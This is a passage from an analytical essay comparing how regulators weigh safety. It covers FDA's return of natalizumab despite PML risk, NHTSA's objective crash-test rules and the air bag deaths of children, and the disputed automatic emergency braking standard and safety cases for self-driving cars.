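FDA's reviewers left the matter open for the advisory committee that met in March 2006. They told the committee there was substantial evidence that the drug reduced relapses and had a "modest benefit" in preventing disability. But the risk of PML was "not well-quantified", and it was unclear for which patients the balance would be acceptable. The agency asked the committee to consider several groups separately, including patients who had never tried another treatment and those for whom other treatments had failed.

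The committee voted 12–0 to let the drug return. Members thought patients who got no relief from existing drugs should have the option, according to a news report reposted on the patient forum This Is MS. The report quoted the chairman, Karl Kieburtz, as saying that most people in the studies neither relapsed nor became more disabled. In *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) in Natalizumab-Treated Patients*, an account from FDA's neurology division, Jones and Katz also attribute the vote to the drug's effect on relapses.

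The members split 7–5 in favor of making natalizumab available as a first treatment, according to FDAnews' *Panel Recommends Returning Tysabri to Market*. Neurologists outside the panel were also cautious. Hillel Panitch of the University of Vermont called the 1 in 1,000 estimate "only a guess" in Psychiatric Times' *FDA Advisory Panel Recommends Approval of Tysabri*. Pat Coyle of Stony Brook said she was unlikely to give the drug to previously untreated patients until longer-term safety data were available, since other treatments existed.

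FDA allowed sales to resume in June 2006, on narrower terms than the committee's majority had supported. FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* describes the drug as meant for patients who had not responded adequately to other treatments or could not tolerate them. Patients were to take it alone, because FDA did not know how other immune drugs would affect the risk. The trial of natalizumab combined with an interferon had also shown a smaller benefit, with disability progressing in 23 percent of patients instead of 29 percent.

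Biogen had first proposed a voluntary safety program, but FDA wanted a mandatory one. Under the program, called TOUCH:

- Only registered doctors, pharmacies and infusion centers could handle the drug, and only enrolled patients could receive it.
- Doctors had to obtain a brain scan before treatment, to help them distinguish PML from multiple sclerosis later.
- Doctors had to evaluate patients three and six months after the first infusion, and every six months after that.
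- Staff had to complete a checklist before each infusion. If any answer suggested a problem, they could not proceed without specific permission from the prescribing doctor.
- If a center did not return the checklist, the company generally stopped sending the drug for that patient.

Limiting the drug to patients without a good alternative meant that those who took it had more to gain, and excluding patients on other immune drugs was meant to reduce the risk. The checklist could help doctors catch an infection early but could not prevent one. Jones and Katz ended their presentation on the program by asking whether it really helped.

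The program also recorded both the infections and the number of people treated, so FDA could calculate the risk and update the label. This second use is easier to defend. The companies ran the program and reported to FDA. Leslie Weiner, a neurologist at the University of Southern California, had objected in Psychiatric Times to company control of the planned patient registry and wanted an independent committee to manage it.

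### How the estimate changed

In 2008 FDA reported two new cases in patients who had not recently taken other immune drugs, so restricting natalizumab to use on its own had not removed the danger. The review *Neuroimaging of Natalizumab Complications in Multiple Sclerosis* reports 566 confirmed cases worldwide by June 2015, or 3.96 per 1,000 patients. *Natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy* (Glenn, Berger and McEntire, 2025) gives a rate of 3.43 per 1,000 as of February 2024.

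The later rates are more than three times the 2006 estimate, but many patients have since taken natalizumab for much longer than 18 months, and the risk rises with time, especially after two years. The estimate was accurate enough for the period it covered but a poor guide to long-term treatment.

Researchers also learned to identify which patients were at higher risk. A blood test for antibodies to the JC virus shows whether a person has probably been infected with it. Glenn and colleagues cite estimates that the brain infection occurs in 1 in 10,000 natalizumab patients who test negative, and in 1 in 113 of those with high antibody levels after two to four years of treatment. If the drug continued to spare 120 people per 1,000 a worsening every two years, only about 14 people in the high-risk group would be spared a worsening for each one who developed the brain infection.

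The test misses about 2.5 percent of infections, and in one study 10.9 percent of patients who had tested negative became positive during treatment, so doctors repeat it about every six months. Survival has improved to 70 percent or more in some studies, although many survivors have lasting disabilities. Natalizumab has remained in use because doctors can now direct it toward patients for whom the balance of benefit and risk is better.

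### Opacity and inconsistency

Critics can object that outsiders cannot check judgments like these. FDA did not say how many cases of PML it would have accepted in return for the benefits, so nobody could test whether it applied the same ratio to other drugs. The committee's experts had the same data but split 7–5 on who should receive the drug.

FDA may also have been inconsistent in the first approval. It had required two years of results for every earlier multiple sclerosis drug, but accepted one year for natalizumab, without consulting an advisory committee. Edward Allera, a food and drug lawyer, suggested in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Advisory Committee Recommends Tysabri Return* that a committee might have eased some of the concerns. FDA defended its decision by saying that natalizumab was about twice as effective against relapses as the standard drugs, and helped patients who were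 still having relapses on one of them. Those are good reasons to treat it differently, but a shorter trial also leaves less time for a delayed harm to appear.

FDA concedes that its assessment "inevitably involves a qualitative, subjective judgment". It says that each decision depends on the disease, the alternatives and the evidence, and that a structured record makes the reasoning visible. Reviewers have used the framework in their standard templates since 2013 for biologics and 2015 for other drugs, and FDA publishes reviews of the products it approves. Drug makers may submit numerical models of benefit and risk, but FDA will not let a model's result determine the decision.

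The framework addresses the complaint about opacity better than the complaint about inconsistency. A reader can see which harms FDA considered and why it thought the benefits were greater. But the framework assigns no weights to benefits and harms, so two reviewers could agree on every fact and still disagree about approval. The NRC does use such a weight, a dollar value for avoided radiation, but it did not settle the dispute over filtered vents. Fixing how many relapses count as equal to one death would not settle every case either, and it would ignore differences in what patients value.

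### Patients who take both the benefit and the risk

The judgment on natalizumab is easier to accept because the people who bore the risk were also the ones who could benefit. When the drug returned, nobody could predict which of 1,000 patients would develop PML, or which 120 would avoid worsening disability. Each patient accepted a small chance of terrible harm in exchange for a much larger chance of benefit. Patients could also decline treatment. Doctors had to explain the risk of PML and obtain patients' consent acknowledging it, according to California Healthline's *FDA Approves Restricted Return of Tysabri*.

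Jill Alvarez, another food and drug lawyer, told Pharmaceutical Executive that the agency, the manufacturer and patients should share decisions about risk when a disease is serious and has few alternative treatments. Consent has a limited role in that arrangement, because FDA must first find that the drug's benefits reasonably justify its risks for the intended patients. The plaintiffs in *Rutherford* were willing to take Laetrile, but their willingness could not replace that finding. Once FDA has made it, patients who value the benefit less or fear the harm more can still decline the drug.

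Some drugs also endanger people who never agreed to take them. For opioid painkillers, FDA counts the risks of misuse and accidental exposure among people other than the patient, and for vaccines it considers how the disease spreads. One person's consent cannot justify harm to another, so officials have to weigh some people's gains against other people's losses. FDA's method works best when the people who bear a drug's risks are mostly those who stand to benefit and can consent. A benefit-risk test for catastrophic AI risks, such as the one in the FRONTIER Act, could not assume that this condition holds.

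## Air bags and the demand for objective crash tests

NHTSA must state vehicle standards in objective terms, so it cannot judge a car the way FDA can judge a drug, by relying on experts to weigh very different harms and benefits. Standard 208, on protecting people inside a vehicle in a crash, shows how far an agency can turn safety into measurements. According to NHTSA's *Standard No. 208; Occupant crash protection* (2016), it aims to reduce deaths and injuries partly by limiting "forces and accelerations measured on anthropomorphic dummies in test crashes".

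The standard began in 1967 as a requirement to install seat belts, but few people wore them. In the early 1970s, about 20 to 30 percent of occupants used lap belts, and 1 to 5 percent used a lap belt with a shoulder harness. NHTSA therefore turned to passive restraints, which work without any action by the occupant. Its rule gave manufacturers until August 1975 to protect occupants this way in frontal, angled, side and rollover crashes. The rule did not mention air bags, but manufacturers argued that nothing else could meet it.

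### *Chrysler* and technology still in development

Chrysler, Ford, American Motors, Jeep and an association of importers challenged the rule in the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court. They argued that NHTSA could require only devices ready to install. Peck (1972), in *Chrysler Corp. v. Department of Transportation*, rejected this argument for a divided court. The industry had asked Congress to tie safety standards to feasible devices and its usual pace of model changes, but Congress had not done so. If NHTSA could require only existing technology, manufacturers would decide how fast safety improved, as they had before the 1966 act.

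The court said NHTSA could not demand the impossible or put a manufacturer out of business. If air bags turned out to need more work as the deadline approached, the agency should consider delaying, changing or even abandoning the requirement.

The court also let NHTSA choose air bags over belts, although the evidence was mixed. In a Swedish study of more than 28,000 accidents, nobody wearing a lap and shoulder belt died in a crash below 60 miles per hour. Belts also worked better in rollovers and multiple impacts. But air bags spread the force over more of the body and could protect people who did not buckle up.

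NHTSA lost on a narrower point, the design of the test dummy.

### What "objective" required

Peck adopted a definition of objectivity from the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group. It has three parts:

- A test must give identical results when testers exactly duplicate its conditions.
- A rational procedure must show decisively whether the vehicle complies.
- Compliance must depend on readings from instruments, not on anyone's subjective opinion.

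These demands follow from self-certification. A manufacturer that certified a noncomplying car faced a penalty of up to $1,000 per vehicle, to a maximum of $400,000, so it needed to know that the government's test would give the same result as its own.

NHTSA had borrowed its dummy from a recommended practice of the Society of Automotive Engineers, which did not fully specify several important properties. The neck could be very stiff or very flexible, which changed the forces on the head. The head only had to be shaped like a human head, with room for instruments and a pliable covering of no stated thickness. Two dummies that both met the specification could record very different chest decelerations, and a car could therefore pass with one and fail with the other.

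The engineers' own subcommittee had said that the document could serve only as a guide. NHTSA had called the dummy the best available, but never fully objective. It promised to specify a better one later. Until then, it would disregard a failure in its own test if it concluded that a difference between dummies explained the result.

Peck called this assurance "illusory" because it left officials to make as many as three subjective judgments. The government could make a manufacturer develop a new safety device, but could not also make it develop the instrument for measuring that device.

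The Center for Auto Safety had criticized the dummy during the rulemaking, but it warned the court against striking down the standard over a test procedure, which it considered a minor part of the rule. The court replied that the injury limits and test procedures were the main part, because manufacturers could choose whatever hardware they liked. It struck down only the paragraph on the dummy, but told NHTSA to delay the passive-restraint deadline until a reasonable time after the agency had specified a proper dummy. It also told NHTSA to reconsider the rule for convertibles, which could not pass a rollover test with a soft top.

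An objective test could still rely on human observation. The rollover test required the dummy to stay inside the car, which an observer could check by looking. The court considered such a check objective as long as it left no room for disagreement.

The manufacturers had also argued that the dummy predicted injury to people poorly, but the court did not decide that question. A dummy can give the same reading every time and still predict human injuries inaccurately, so a test can satisfy the court's definition without being realistic.

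NHTSA's later specifications show how much detail an objective instrument needs. Under 49 C.F.R. § 572.112, which covers a dummy for side-impact tests, technicians drop the dummy's head 200 millimeters onto a steel plate. The regulation specifies the plate's size, thickness and surface finish. The head's peak acceleration must be between 120 and 150 g, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity. Technicians must wait at least two hours before dropping the same head again.

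### Truck brakes and the meaning of "practicable"

In *Paccar*, the 1978 case on truck brakes, the Ninth Circuit found that a test can be objective and still be unlawful. NHTSA's Standard 121 required heavy trucks to stop in a much shorter distance without leaving their lane or locking their wheels for more than a moment. The agency measured the slickness of the test track by its skid number, which was 75 for a dry road and 30 for a wet one.

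The court accepted that this was objective, because a truck would stop in the same distance whenever the friction was the same. But the friction of a real track changes with time and use. A manufacturer could not be sure that its track matched the government's, so it would have to build trucks to stop on a slicker surface than the standard specified, which made the procedure impracticable. NHTSA answered that it left a margin by testing on a stickier surface, with a skid number of 85. The court replied in *Paccar Inc v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* that such "informal assurances are not enough".

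Small companies that turned another firm's chassis into a dump truck or garbage truck had a related problem. They could not afford to road-test each vehicle. NHTSA suggested they might show due care in other ways, such as calculation, but its regulations did not mention any of these alternatives. The court told the agency to specify a method that it would accept and these companies could afford.

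The brakes were a more serious problem. NHTSA first proposed that a truck traveling at 60 miles per hour stop within 217 feet, then relaxed the limit in stages to 293 feet. To comply, manufacturers fitted stronger front brakes and antilock devices, small computers that released a brake when its wheel began to lock. These devices had worked in some cars and aircraft, but many failed in mass-produced trucks, some because of radio interference. When one failed, the stronger brakes could make a truck pull to one side or jackknife.

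Spot checks by Consolidated Freightways and General Motors found that 65 percent and 59 percent, respectively, of the antilock devices they checked on new trailers were not working properly. The absolute numbers were small, but NHTSA had done little to find out more. More than a year after the standard took effect, the agency had done no compliance testing and had examined only three tractor-trailers with the new equipment. The court threw out the required stopping distances from 60 miles per hour until NHTSA had better evidence that the equipment was reliable in use. It held that an agency must make reasonably sure that its rules do not make the roads more dangerous.

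Under *Paccar*, NHTSA therefore also has to check what equipment manufacturers build to pass its test and how that equipment performs after the sale. The words "objective" and "practicable" do not make this duty obvious.

Jones's 1988 account of "practicable", which emphasizes cost, technology and public acceptance, helps define the limits of this duty. A rule may cause economic hardship and still be lawful, especially if it addresses a major hazard. Practicability also matters less for an optional provision, because no manufacturer has to use it. On public acceptance, Jones cites a 1979 ruling that NHTSA must know that "motorists will avail themselves of the safety system". NHTSA had already learned this with Standard 208. In the early 1970s, manufacturers could comply by installing an interlock that kept the engine from starting until people in the front seats had buckled up. Drivers disliked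 it so much that in 1974 Congress barred NHTSA from requiring it.

### Withdrawing a standard

In 1981 NHTSA withdrew its requirement for automatic protection before it took effect. Most manufacturers planned to comply by installing automatic belts that occupants could detach, and the agency predicted that many people would leave them detached. It concluded that the safety benefits might be too small to justify the cost.

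The Supreme Court rejected this reasoning in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). As Jones describes the decision, NHTSA had to reexamine its finding that the benefits might be minimal and then reconsider whether the costs were reasonable. The Court also faulted NHTSA for not considering the obvious alternative of requiring air bags alone.

An agency that withdraws a safety standard must therefore explain why and address the evidence that led it to adopt the standard. The Court relied on general administrative law, so the same duty applies to the NRC as it relaxes its reactor rules, even though the backfit rule does not require a cost justification.

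NHTSA restored automatic protection in 1984 and let manufacturers choose between air bags and automatic belts. Buyers came to prefer air bags, and in 1991 Congress made them mandatory for all new cars from September 1997 and for light trucks a year later.

### A crash test in full

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000) sets out the tests that replaced the original ones. In the basic frontal test, technicians place a dummy in each front seat and run the vehicle into a rigid, fixed barrier. The test speed is up to 25 miles per hour with unbelted dummies. With belted dummies, it was up to 30 at first, then up to 35 for the mid-sized male dummy in a second stage. NHTSA's laboratory manual, *TP-208 Occupant Crash Protection*, also standardizes the preparations, with appendices on how to position a dummy and check the recording equipment.

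For the dummy that represents a mid-sized man, the vehicle passes if the readings stay within these limits:

| Part of the body | Limit |
|---|---|
| Head | Head injury criterion of 700, calculated over no more than 15 milliseconds |
| Neck | 1.0 on an index that combines bending with stretching or compression, plus separate limits on stretching and compression |
| Chest | Acceleration of 60 g, apart from very brief peaks, and compression of 63 millimeters |
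| Upper legs | Force of 10 kilonewtons (2,250 pounds) along each thigh |
| Whole body | Every part of the dummy stays inside the passenger compartment |

The head injury criterion, or HIC, combines how hard the head accelerates with how long the acceleration lasts:

HIC = maximum of (t₂ − t₁) × [ (1 / (t₂ − t₁)) × ∫ a(t) dt ]^2.5

Here a(t) is the acceleration of the dummy's head in g. The integral runs from time t₁ to time t₂, in seconds, which may be no more than 0.015 seconds apart. A computer raises the average acceleration between these times to the power of 2.5 and multiplies the result by the length of the interval. It does this for every possible interval and keeps the highest score.

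If the head slows at a constant rate for exactly 15 milliseconds, the average is simply that rate:

- At 60 g, the score is 0.015 × 60^2.5 ≈ 418, and the vehicle passes.
- At 80 g, the score is 0.015 × 80^2.5 ≈ 859, and the vehicle fails.

The deceleration rises by a third, but the score roughly doubles because of the exponent. A constant deceleration of about 74 g would just reach the limit. In a 2015 research crash, NHTSA ran a moving barrier at about 56 miles per hour into the front left of a parked Ford pickup. It used a newer type of dummy and recorded scores of 224 for the driver and 152 for the passenger.

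Before 2000, the limit was 1,000, and the interval could be as long as 36 milliseconds. The 80 g deceleration in the example would have scored the same 859 and passed. NHTSA made the change on the industry's recommendation. The agency found the new limit stricter for impacts shorter than about 25 milliseconds, and wanted this extra margin for children and small adults.

Choosing the limit took judgment. The data behind the criterion came from experiments on skull fractures in cadavers, mostly of elderly people. When NHTSA scaled the adult limit of 700 to a six-year-old's size and tissue strength, it got 723. The agency kept 700 for the child because it had no evidence that a child's head could tolerate more than an adult's. An objective safety standard still depends on such judgments, but the agency makes them when it writes the standard, so nobody has to make them again when testing a car.

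### Air bags that killed children

Until 1997, Standard 208 tested unbelted protection with a mid-sized male dummy in a normal seating position, at speeds up to 30 miles per hour. An unbelted man keeps moving toward the steering wheel or dashboard when the car stops, so an air bag has to fill the space before he gets there. Manufacturers met the test with bags that inflated very fast.

An air bag pushes hardest as it starts to inflate. Someone already leaning against it can suffer a fatal blow to the head or neck, even in a crash that would otherwise have caused no serious injury. By April 2000, NHTSA had confirmed that air bags had killed 92 children, all of whom were very close to the dashboard when the bag inflated. Eighteen were infants in rear-facing seats in front of the air bag. Almost all of the other 74 were unrestrained, and braking before the crash had thrown most of them forward.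 Short drivers were also at risk because they sat close to the wheel. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (1997), 10 of the first 21 drivers killed were no taller than 5 feet 2 inches.

The two rules give these totals since air bags came into use:

| | By February 1997 | By spring 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers saved (estimate) | 1,639 | 4,496 |
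| Drivers killed by air bags | 21 | 60 |
| Front passengers saved (estimate) | 189 | 807 |
| Children killed by air bags | 38 | 92 |
| Adult passengers killed by air bags | 2 | 6 |

By 2000, air bags had saved an estimated 5,303 people and killed 158, and the agency was still investigating another 38 deaths. Driver air bags had saved about 75 people for each one they killed, but passenger air bags had saved only about eight, up from fewer than five in 1997. These ratios are approximate because they compare a statistical estimate of lives saved with a count of investigated deaths.

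People disagreed about how much the standard was to blame. The Center for Auto Safety pointed out that the standard did not prohibit weaker bags. NHTSA added that manufacturers had always been free to use bags with two levels of force, to switch a bag off when a child was in front of it, or to raise the crash speed at which it inflated. The agency had mentioned some of these options as early as 1984. But it acknowledged that many vehicles would fail the 30-mile-per-hour test if their manufacturers substantially weakened the bags.

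The test made air bags more dangerous to children, although it did not force manufacturers to build bags that killed them. A manufacturer using a bag with a single level of force could not make it much gentler for a child without risking a failure with the adult dummy. No test in the standard used a child dummy, so a manufacturer got no credit for protecting children from the bag in some other way.

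### The changes of 1997 and 2000

NHTSA wanted manufacturers to weaken their air bags quickly, by an average of 20 to 35 percent. It had concluded that the 1991 law did not allow it to abolish the unbelted test, although it asked for public comment on the idea. In March 1997 it introduced a temporary alternative. A manufacturer could mount all or part of a car on a sled and slow the sled from 30 miles per hour in a set pattern, instead of crashing a whole car.

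This test was easier to repeat but less realistic. It did not show how a car's structure crushed or how its steering column moved, and it left out angled crashes. The industry's first version, in which the sled slowed over 143 milliseconds, was so gentle that a vehicle could meet the existing injury limits without an air bag. The industry then proposed a harsher version lasting 125 milliseconds, but NHTSA found that one vehicle could still narrowly meet those limits without an air bag. NHTSA therefore relied on new neck limits, which vehicles in its tests could not meet unless the bag inflated.

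Two safety groups, the Center for Auto Safety and the Parents' Coalition for Air Bag Warnings, opposed weaker bags because they feared that more adults would die in severe crashes. The coalition argued that switches and a higher trigger speed could save the children without more adult deaths. NHTSA replied that weakening the bags was the quickest remedy for many vehicles, and that manufacturers could already raise the trigger speed.

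NHTSA accepted that the change might cause more deaths than it prevented in the short term. It gave priority to young children because they depend on others for protection, while unbelted teenagers and adults could wear seat belts. It also feared that the public would reject air bags altogether if they kept killing children in minor crashes. The agency was weighing some people's lives against others', as FDA does when a drug endangers people who never agreed to take it, and measurements from crash-test dummies could not have settled how to do that.

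The early results were better than the opponents had feared. NHTSA compared deaths caused by air bags during each group of vehicles' first 27 months on the road. The rate for 1998 models was 0.48 per million registered vehicles, 66 percent below the average of 1.43 for 1996 and 1997 models. Changes in behavior explain part of the fall. According to the agency's fatal-crash records, the share of infants and toddlers riding in the back of cars with passenger air bags rose from about 70 percent in 1995 to about 90 percent in 1999. Preliminary data showed no loss of protection in frontal crashes.

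In 1998 Congress told NHTSA to improve protection for people of different sizes while minimizing the danger from air bags. The agency's rule of May 2000 added dummies representing a small woman, a six-year-old, a three-year-old and a one-year-old. Manufacturers could make the passenger bag switch off when a child was present, or make it inflate gently enough to meet injury limits with a child dummy against the dashboard. On the driver's side, testers would place the small female dummy with its chin on the air bag or on the rim of the steering wheel. Manufacturers had to start phasing in these changes in September 2003.

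The rule also replaced the sled test with a real crash into a barrier, but reduced the top speed for unbelted dummies from 30 to 25 miles per hour. Several consumer and safety groups wanted to keep 30. Manufacturers and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, feared that a 30 mph test could bring back more powerful bags. NHTSA chose 25 as an interim speed. It thought a loss of protection in faster crashes was unlikely but could not rule it out, so it planned several years of research before making a final decision.

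### What a pass proves

A vehicle passes if it keeps certain dummies within set injury limits, in seating positions and at speeds that NHTSA chose. Passing is useful evidence about similar people in similar crashes, but much weaker evidence about people and crashes the test leaves out, as the children's deaths showed.

The frontal test also missed a common cause of head injury. NHTSA (1995) reported that the dummy rarely struck the windshield header (the strip above the windshield) or the pillars on either side of it, so cars that passed the test still had a large hazard. The agency amended another standard, No. 201, to cover impacts with these parts. The Department of Transportation estimated that the new requirements would prevent 873 to 1,192 deaths a year.

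Other gaps come from the measurements themselves. As Mueller explains, U.S. crash tests use HIC to limit the head's linear acceleration. The formula does not include rotation, which can also injure the brain, so a low score does not rule out every serious head injury. A crash test on a new vehicle also cannot show how its equipment will hold up after years of use, which was the problem with the antilock brakes in *Paccar*. Tests of driving software are similarly limited, because no test track can include every situation on the road.

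NHTSA can still order a recall if a car that meets the federal standard turns out to have a dangerous defect. An injured person can also sue over an unreasonably dangerous design, and Peck noted that meeting the standard is not a defense to such a claim.

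## Automatic braking and self-driving cars as a test of software standards

A crash test measures what a car's structure and air bags do to a dummy. In 2024 NHTSA applied the same legal demand for objective tests to software when it issued Standard No. 127, which requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks. These systems use cameras, radar or both to detect a vehicle or pedestrian ahead, warn the driver, and then apply the brakes if the driver does not react.

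### What the tests require

In the main tests, a vehicle approaches a dummy car or a dummy pedestrian at a set speed:

| Hazard | Speed of the test vehicle | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicle | 6–50 mph, or 43–62 mph if the test driver also brakes | Daylight |
| Vehicle moving at 12 mph | 25–50 mph, or 43–62 mph if the test driver also brakes | Daylight |
| Vehicle ahead that starts to brake | 31 or 50 mph | Daylight |
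| Adult walking across from the right | 6–37 mph | Daylight, and darkness with low or high beams |
| Adult running across from the left | 6–37 mph | Daylight |
| Child running out from behind parked cars | 6–31 mph | Daylight |
| Adult standing in the road | 6–34 mph | Daylight, and darkness with low or high beams |
| Adult walking ahead in the same direction | 6–40 mph | Daylight, and darkness with low or high beams |

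A vehicle passes the automatic braking test only if it never touches the pedestrian dummy. Testers may pick any speed within a range, so a manufacturer cannot tune its software to a single speed. The night tests, run at no more than 0.2 lux (about as dim as moonlight), matter because about three-quarters of American pedestrian deaths happen after dark.

Two more tests check for false activation, meaning braking when there is no hazard. The vehicle drives at 50 mph over a steel plate like those road crews lay across trenches in one test, and between two parked cars in the other. The system must not add 0.25 g or more of braking in either test. When NHTSA proposed these tests, it acknowledged that they set only a baseline and could not rule out false braking on real roads.

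The standard also requires, more broadly, that the system brake for an imminent collision with a vehicle at speeds up to 90 mph and with a pedestrian at up to 45 mph. The no-contact tests stop at 62 mph, so between 62 and 90 mph the system must brake, but no test measures how well it does so.

NHTSA expected the standard to prevent at least 360 deaths and over 24,000 injuries each year (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). The agency estimated the cost at about $354 million a year, or $23 per vehicle, because it expected most vehicles to need better software rather than new sensors. That is just under $1 million per life saved, not counting the injuries prevented.

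### The dispute over "no contact"

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the main carmakers' group, objected to the required level of performance, parts of which it considered impractical with current technology, according to FI Showroom's *Feds Sued Over AEB Rule* (2025). The carmakers would have accepted a requirement that cars slow down substantially, instead of stopping completely, in the highest-speed tests. The group did not oppose automatic braking itself. Its members had already promised to install it voluntarily, and its *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation’s Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) called it "a game-changing safety technology".

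They also warned that vehicles would brake earlier than drivers expect, and that the car behind might then hit them. Some simple physics explains the concern. If a car brakes at a constant rate *a* from speed *v*, it must start when the time left before impact is at least

t = v / 2a.

To stop before hitting an obstacle, a car braking hard at 0.9 g must start braking about 0.6 seconds before it would otherwise hit the obstacle if it is traveling at 25 mph, and about 1.3 seconds before if it is traveling at 50 mph. A driver needs roughly 0.8 seconds to swerve two meters to one side at either speed. At 25 mph, an automatic braking system can therefore wait until it is too late to swerve. At 50 mph, it has to brake about half a second before that point, so it will sometimes brake when the driver was about to steer around the obstacle.

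Software adds a problem of reliability. A small change in light or in the angle of approach can change what a camera system detects, so a car may avoid the dummy in most runs and touch it in one. Suppose a system succeeds in 99 percent of runs. Its chance of completing 50 independent runs without contact is

0.99^50 ≈ 0.61.

A vehicle would need to succeed in about 99.9 percent of test runs to have a 95 percent chance of passing. The ban on selling noncompliant vehicles has no allowance for occasional failures, so a careful manufacturer has to design for a much better result than the test seems to require.

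The Alliance and several manufacturers asked NHTSA in June 2024 to reconsider the rule. NHTSA granted only minor requests in its reply, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024). The agency clarified the warning signals and corrected an error in the hidden-pedestrian test, but kept the no-contact requirement.

NHTSA had several reasons for keeping it. Even a slow impact can kill a pedestrian. A collision during testing can also damage the dummy or knock the car's sensors out of alignment, which makes later runs less reliable. The agency had given manufacturers five years to comply, and one car, a 2023 Toyota Corolla Hybrid, had already met the requirements for avoiding other vehicles.

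NHTSA's legal position on feasibility was strong, because *Chrysler* allows it to require technology still in development. The Corolla was weaker evidence, since one car's success at braking for other vehicles does not show that manufacturers can reliably detect pedestrians at night, or that millions of cars will avoid false braking in traffic. In *Paccar*, the antilock devices had also worked in some vehicles before they failed in mass-produced trucks.

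### The lawsuit and the proposed delay

The Alliance sued in the D.C. Circuit on January 17, 2025. The new administration took office three days later and ordered agencies to review recent rules. In February the court agreed to put the case on hold while the Department of Transportation reviewed the standard. The case was still on hold in April 2026, according to Harris and colleagues, so no court has decided whether the no-contact requirement is practicable.

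On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving major manufacturers' deadline for automatic emergency braking from September 1, 2029, to September 1, 2031. Small manufacturers would have until September 2032. The 2029 date remains in force until NHTSA issues a final rule, although the agency's press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, reads as if the extension were complete. The proposal would keep the performance requirements, clarify how far a test speed may vary, and add a procedure to check that a system can detect its own malfunctions.

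NHTSA relies on preliminary tests of 2025 models, which had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. It is also asking for data on two concerns carmakers had raised, practicability and the dangers of unexpected braking. Perez (2026) reported in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the proposal "an unnecessary delay". The group found the decision especially hard to understand because the department is trying to speed up the introduction of self-driving vehicles, which also depend on automatic braking.

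The test results are a legitimate reason to reconsider the date, and the *Chrysler* court expected NHTSA to do so if a technology needed more work. But the tested cars were built four years before the deadline, so the results do not show that manufacturers could not meet it. On NHTSA's estimate, a two-year delay would eventually result in up to about 720 additional deaths if no manufacturer complied early. Manufacturers will probably improve their systems gradually, so the number should be lower.

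### No federal test of driving

Standard 127 covers one decision, whether to brake for something ahead. An automated driving system does all of the driving, at least on certain roads or in certain conditions, and no federal standard tests whether it drives competently. The maker of a robotaxi does not have to show that the vehicle will stop for a school bus, for example, though it must certify that the vehicle meets the standards for such things as brakes and crash protection.

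Vehicles operated by Waymo, the leading American robotaxi operator, repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway service after some drove through construction zones at speed. In July 2026 NHTSA wrote to developers about driverless cars that got in the way of emergency crews.

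Much of NHTSA's recent work on automated vehicles removes obstacles in standards written for human drivers:

- In March 2026 the agency said it would first update the standards on gear selection, windshield defrosting and windshield wipers for vehicles without human controls, according to Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026).
- In June it proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in vehicles that no human will ever drive. The vehicles would still have to meet the same braking performance.
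- It has begun granting American developers exemptions for research and demonstrations that once covered only imported vehicles, as the law firm Sidley noted in its review of the 2026 regulatory agenda.

These changes are sensible in themselves, since a pedal is of little use in a car without a driver. But they do not replace the driving test and license that a state would require of a human driver.

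NHTSA also plans to write tests of driving itself. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said in July that the agency would identify "behavioral competencies" and ways to measure them, and hoped to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. He wanted objective standards, so that a manufacturer "can know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". In 1972 the Sixth Circuit gave much the same reason for rejecting the crash-test dummy.

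The agency planned to ask for public comment in October 2026, before proposing any specific test. In September the U.S. Department of Transportation promised "the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency" in *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*. Fischer (2026) pointed out in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* that the strategy is guidance and creates no binding obligations.

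### Safety cases in Congress

Some regulators and legislators want developers to produce a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough. The developer claims, for example, that its robotaxi is safe on the streets of Phoenix. It divides that claim into smaller ones, such as that the vehicle detects cyclists at night and stops safely if a sensor fails, and supports each smaller claim with simulations, track tests, road data or engineering analysis. A reviewer can challenge any step in the argument, including whether the developer has left out a hazard.

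NHTSA proposed a voluntary version in January 2025. Companies that joined the program would have needed an independent assessment of their safety cases, and in return could have received exemptions from some federal standards.

The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a House bill, would require manufacturers to develop a safety case for each automated driving system and make it available to regulators, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. Manufacturers would have to argue in it that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk of crashes, injury or death. This is close to how existing law defines motor vehicle safety, so the bill would add a written justification without needing a new definition of "safe enough".

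At a House hearing, Michael Brooks, executive director of the Center for Auto Safety, criticized a draft of the bill because companies would not have to submit their safety cases routinely, Smart Cities Dive reported. In written testimony, Brooks (2026) added that companies could begin commercial service "without any notice to the public or even minimal safety evaluation by federal authorities".

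The lack of review before deployment is a serious weakness. A manufacturer could write a poor safety case and still put cars on the road, and NHTSA might read it only after a crash. Without earlier review, a safety case is another form of self-certification, with a less definite standard than a crash test. The duty to write one would still have some value, because a company that has to record its reasoning may find gaps in it, and investigators could later compare its claims with what happened.

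By June 2026 the House Energy and Commerce Committee had passed part of a transportation package without major provisions on automated vehicles, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). A separate bill in the package, BUILD America 250, borrowed some elements of the SELF DRIVE Act for commercial vehicles. Bills that Congress does not enact by early January 2027 will lapse.

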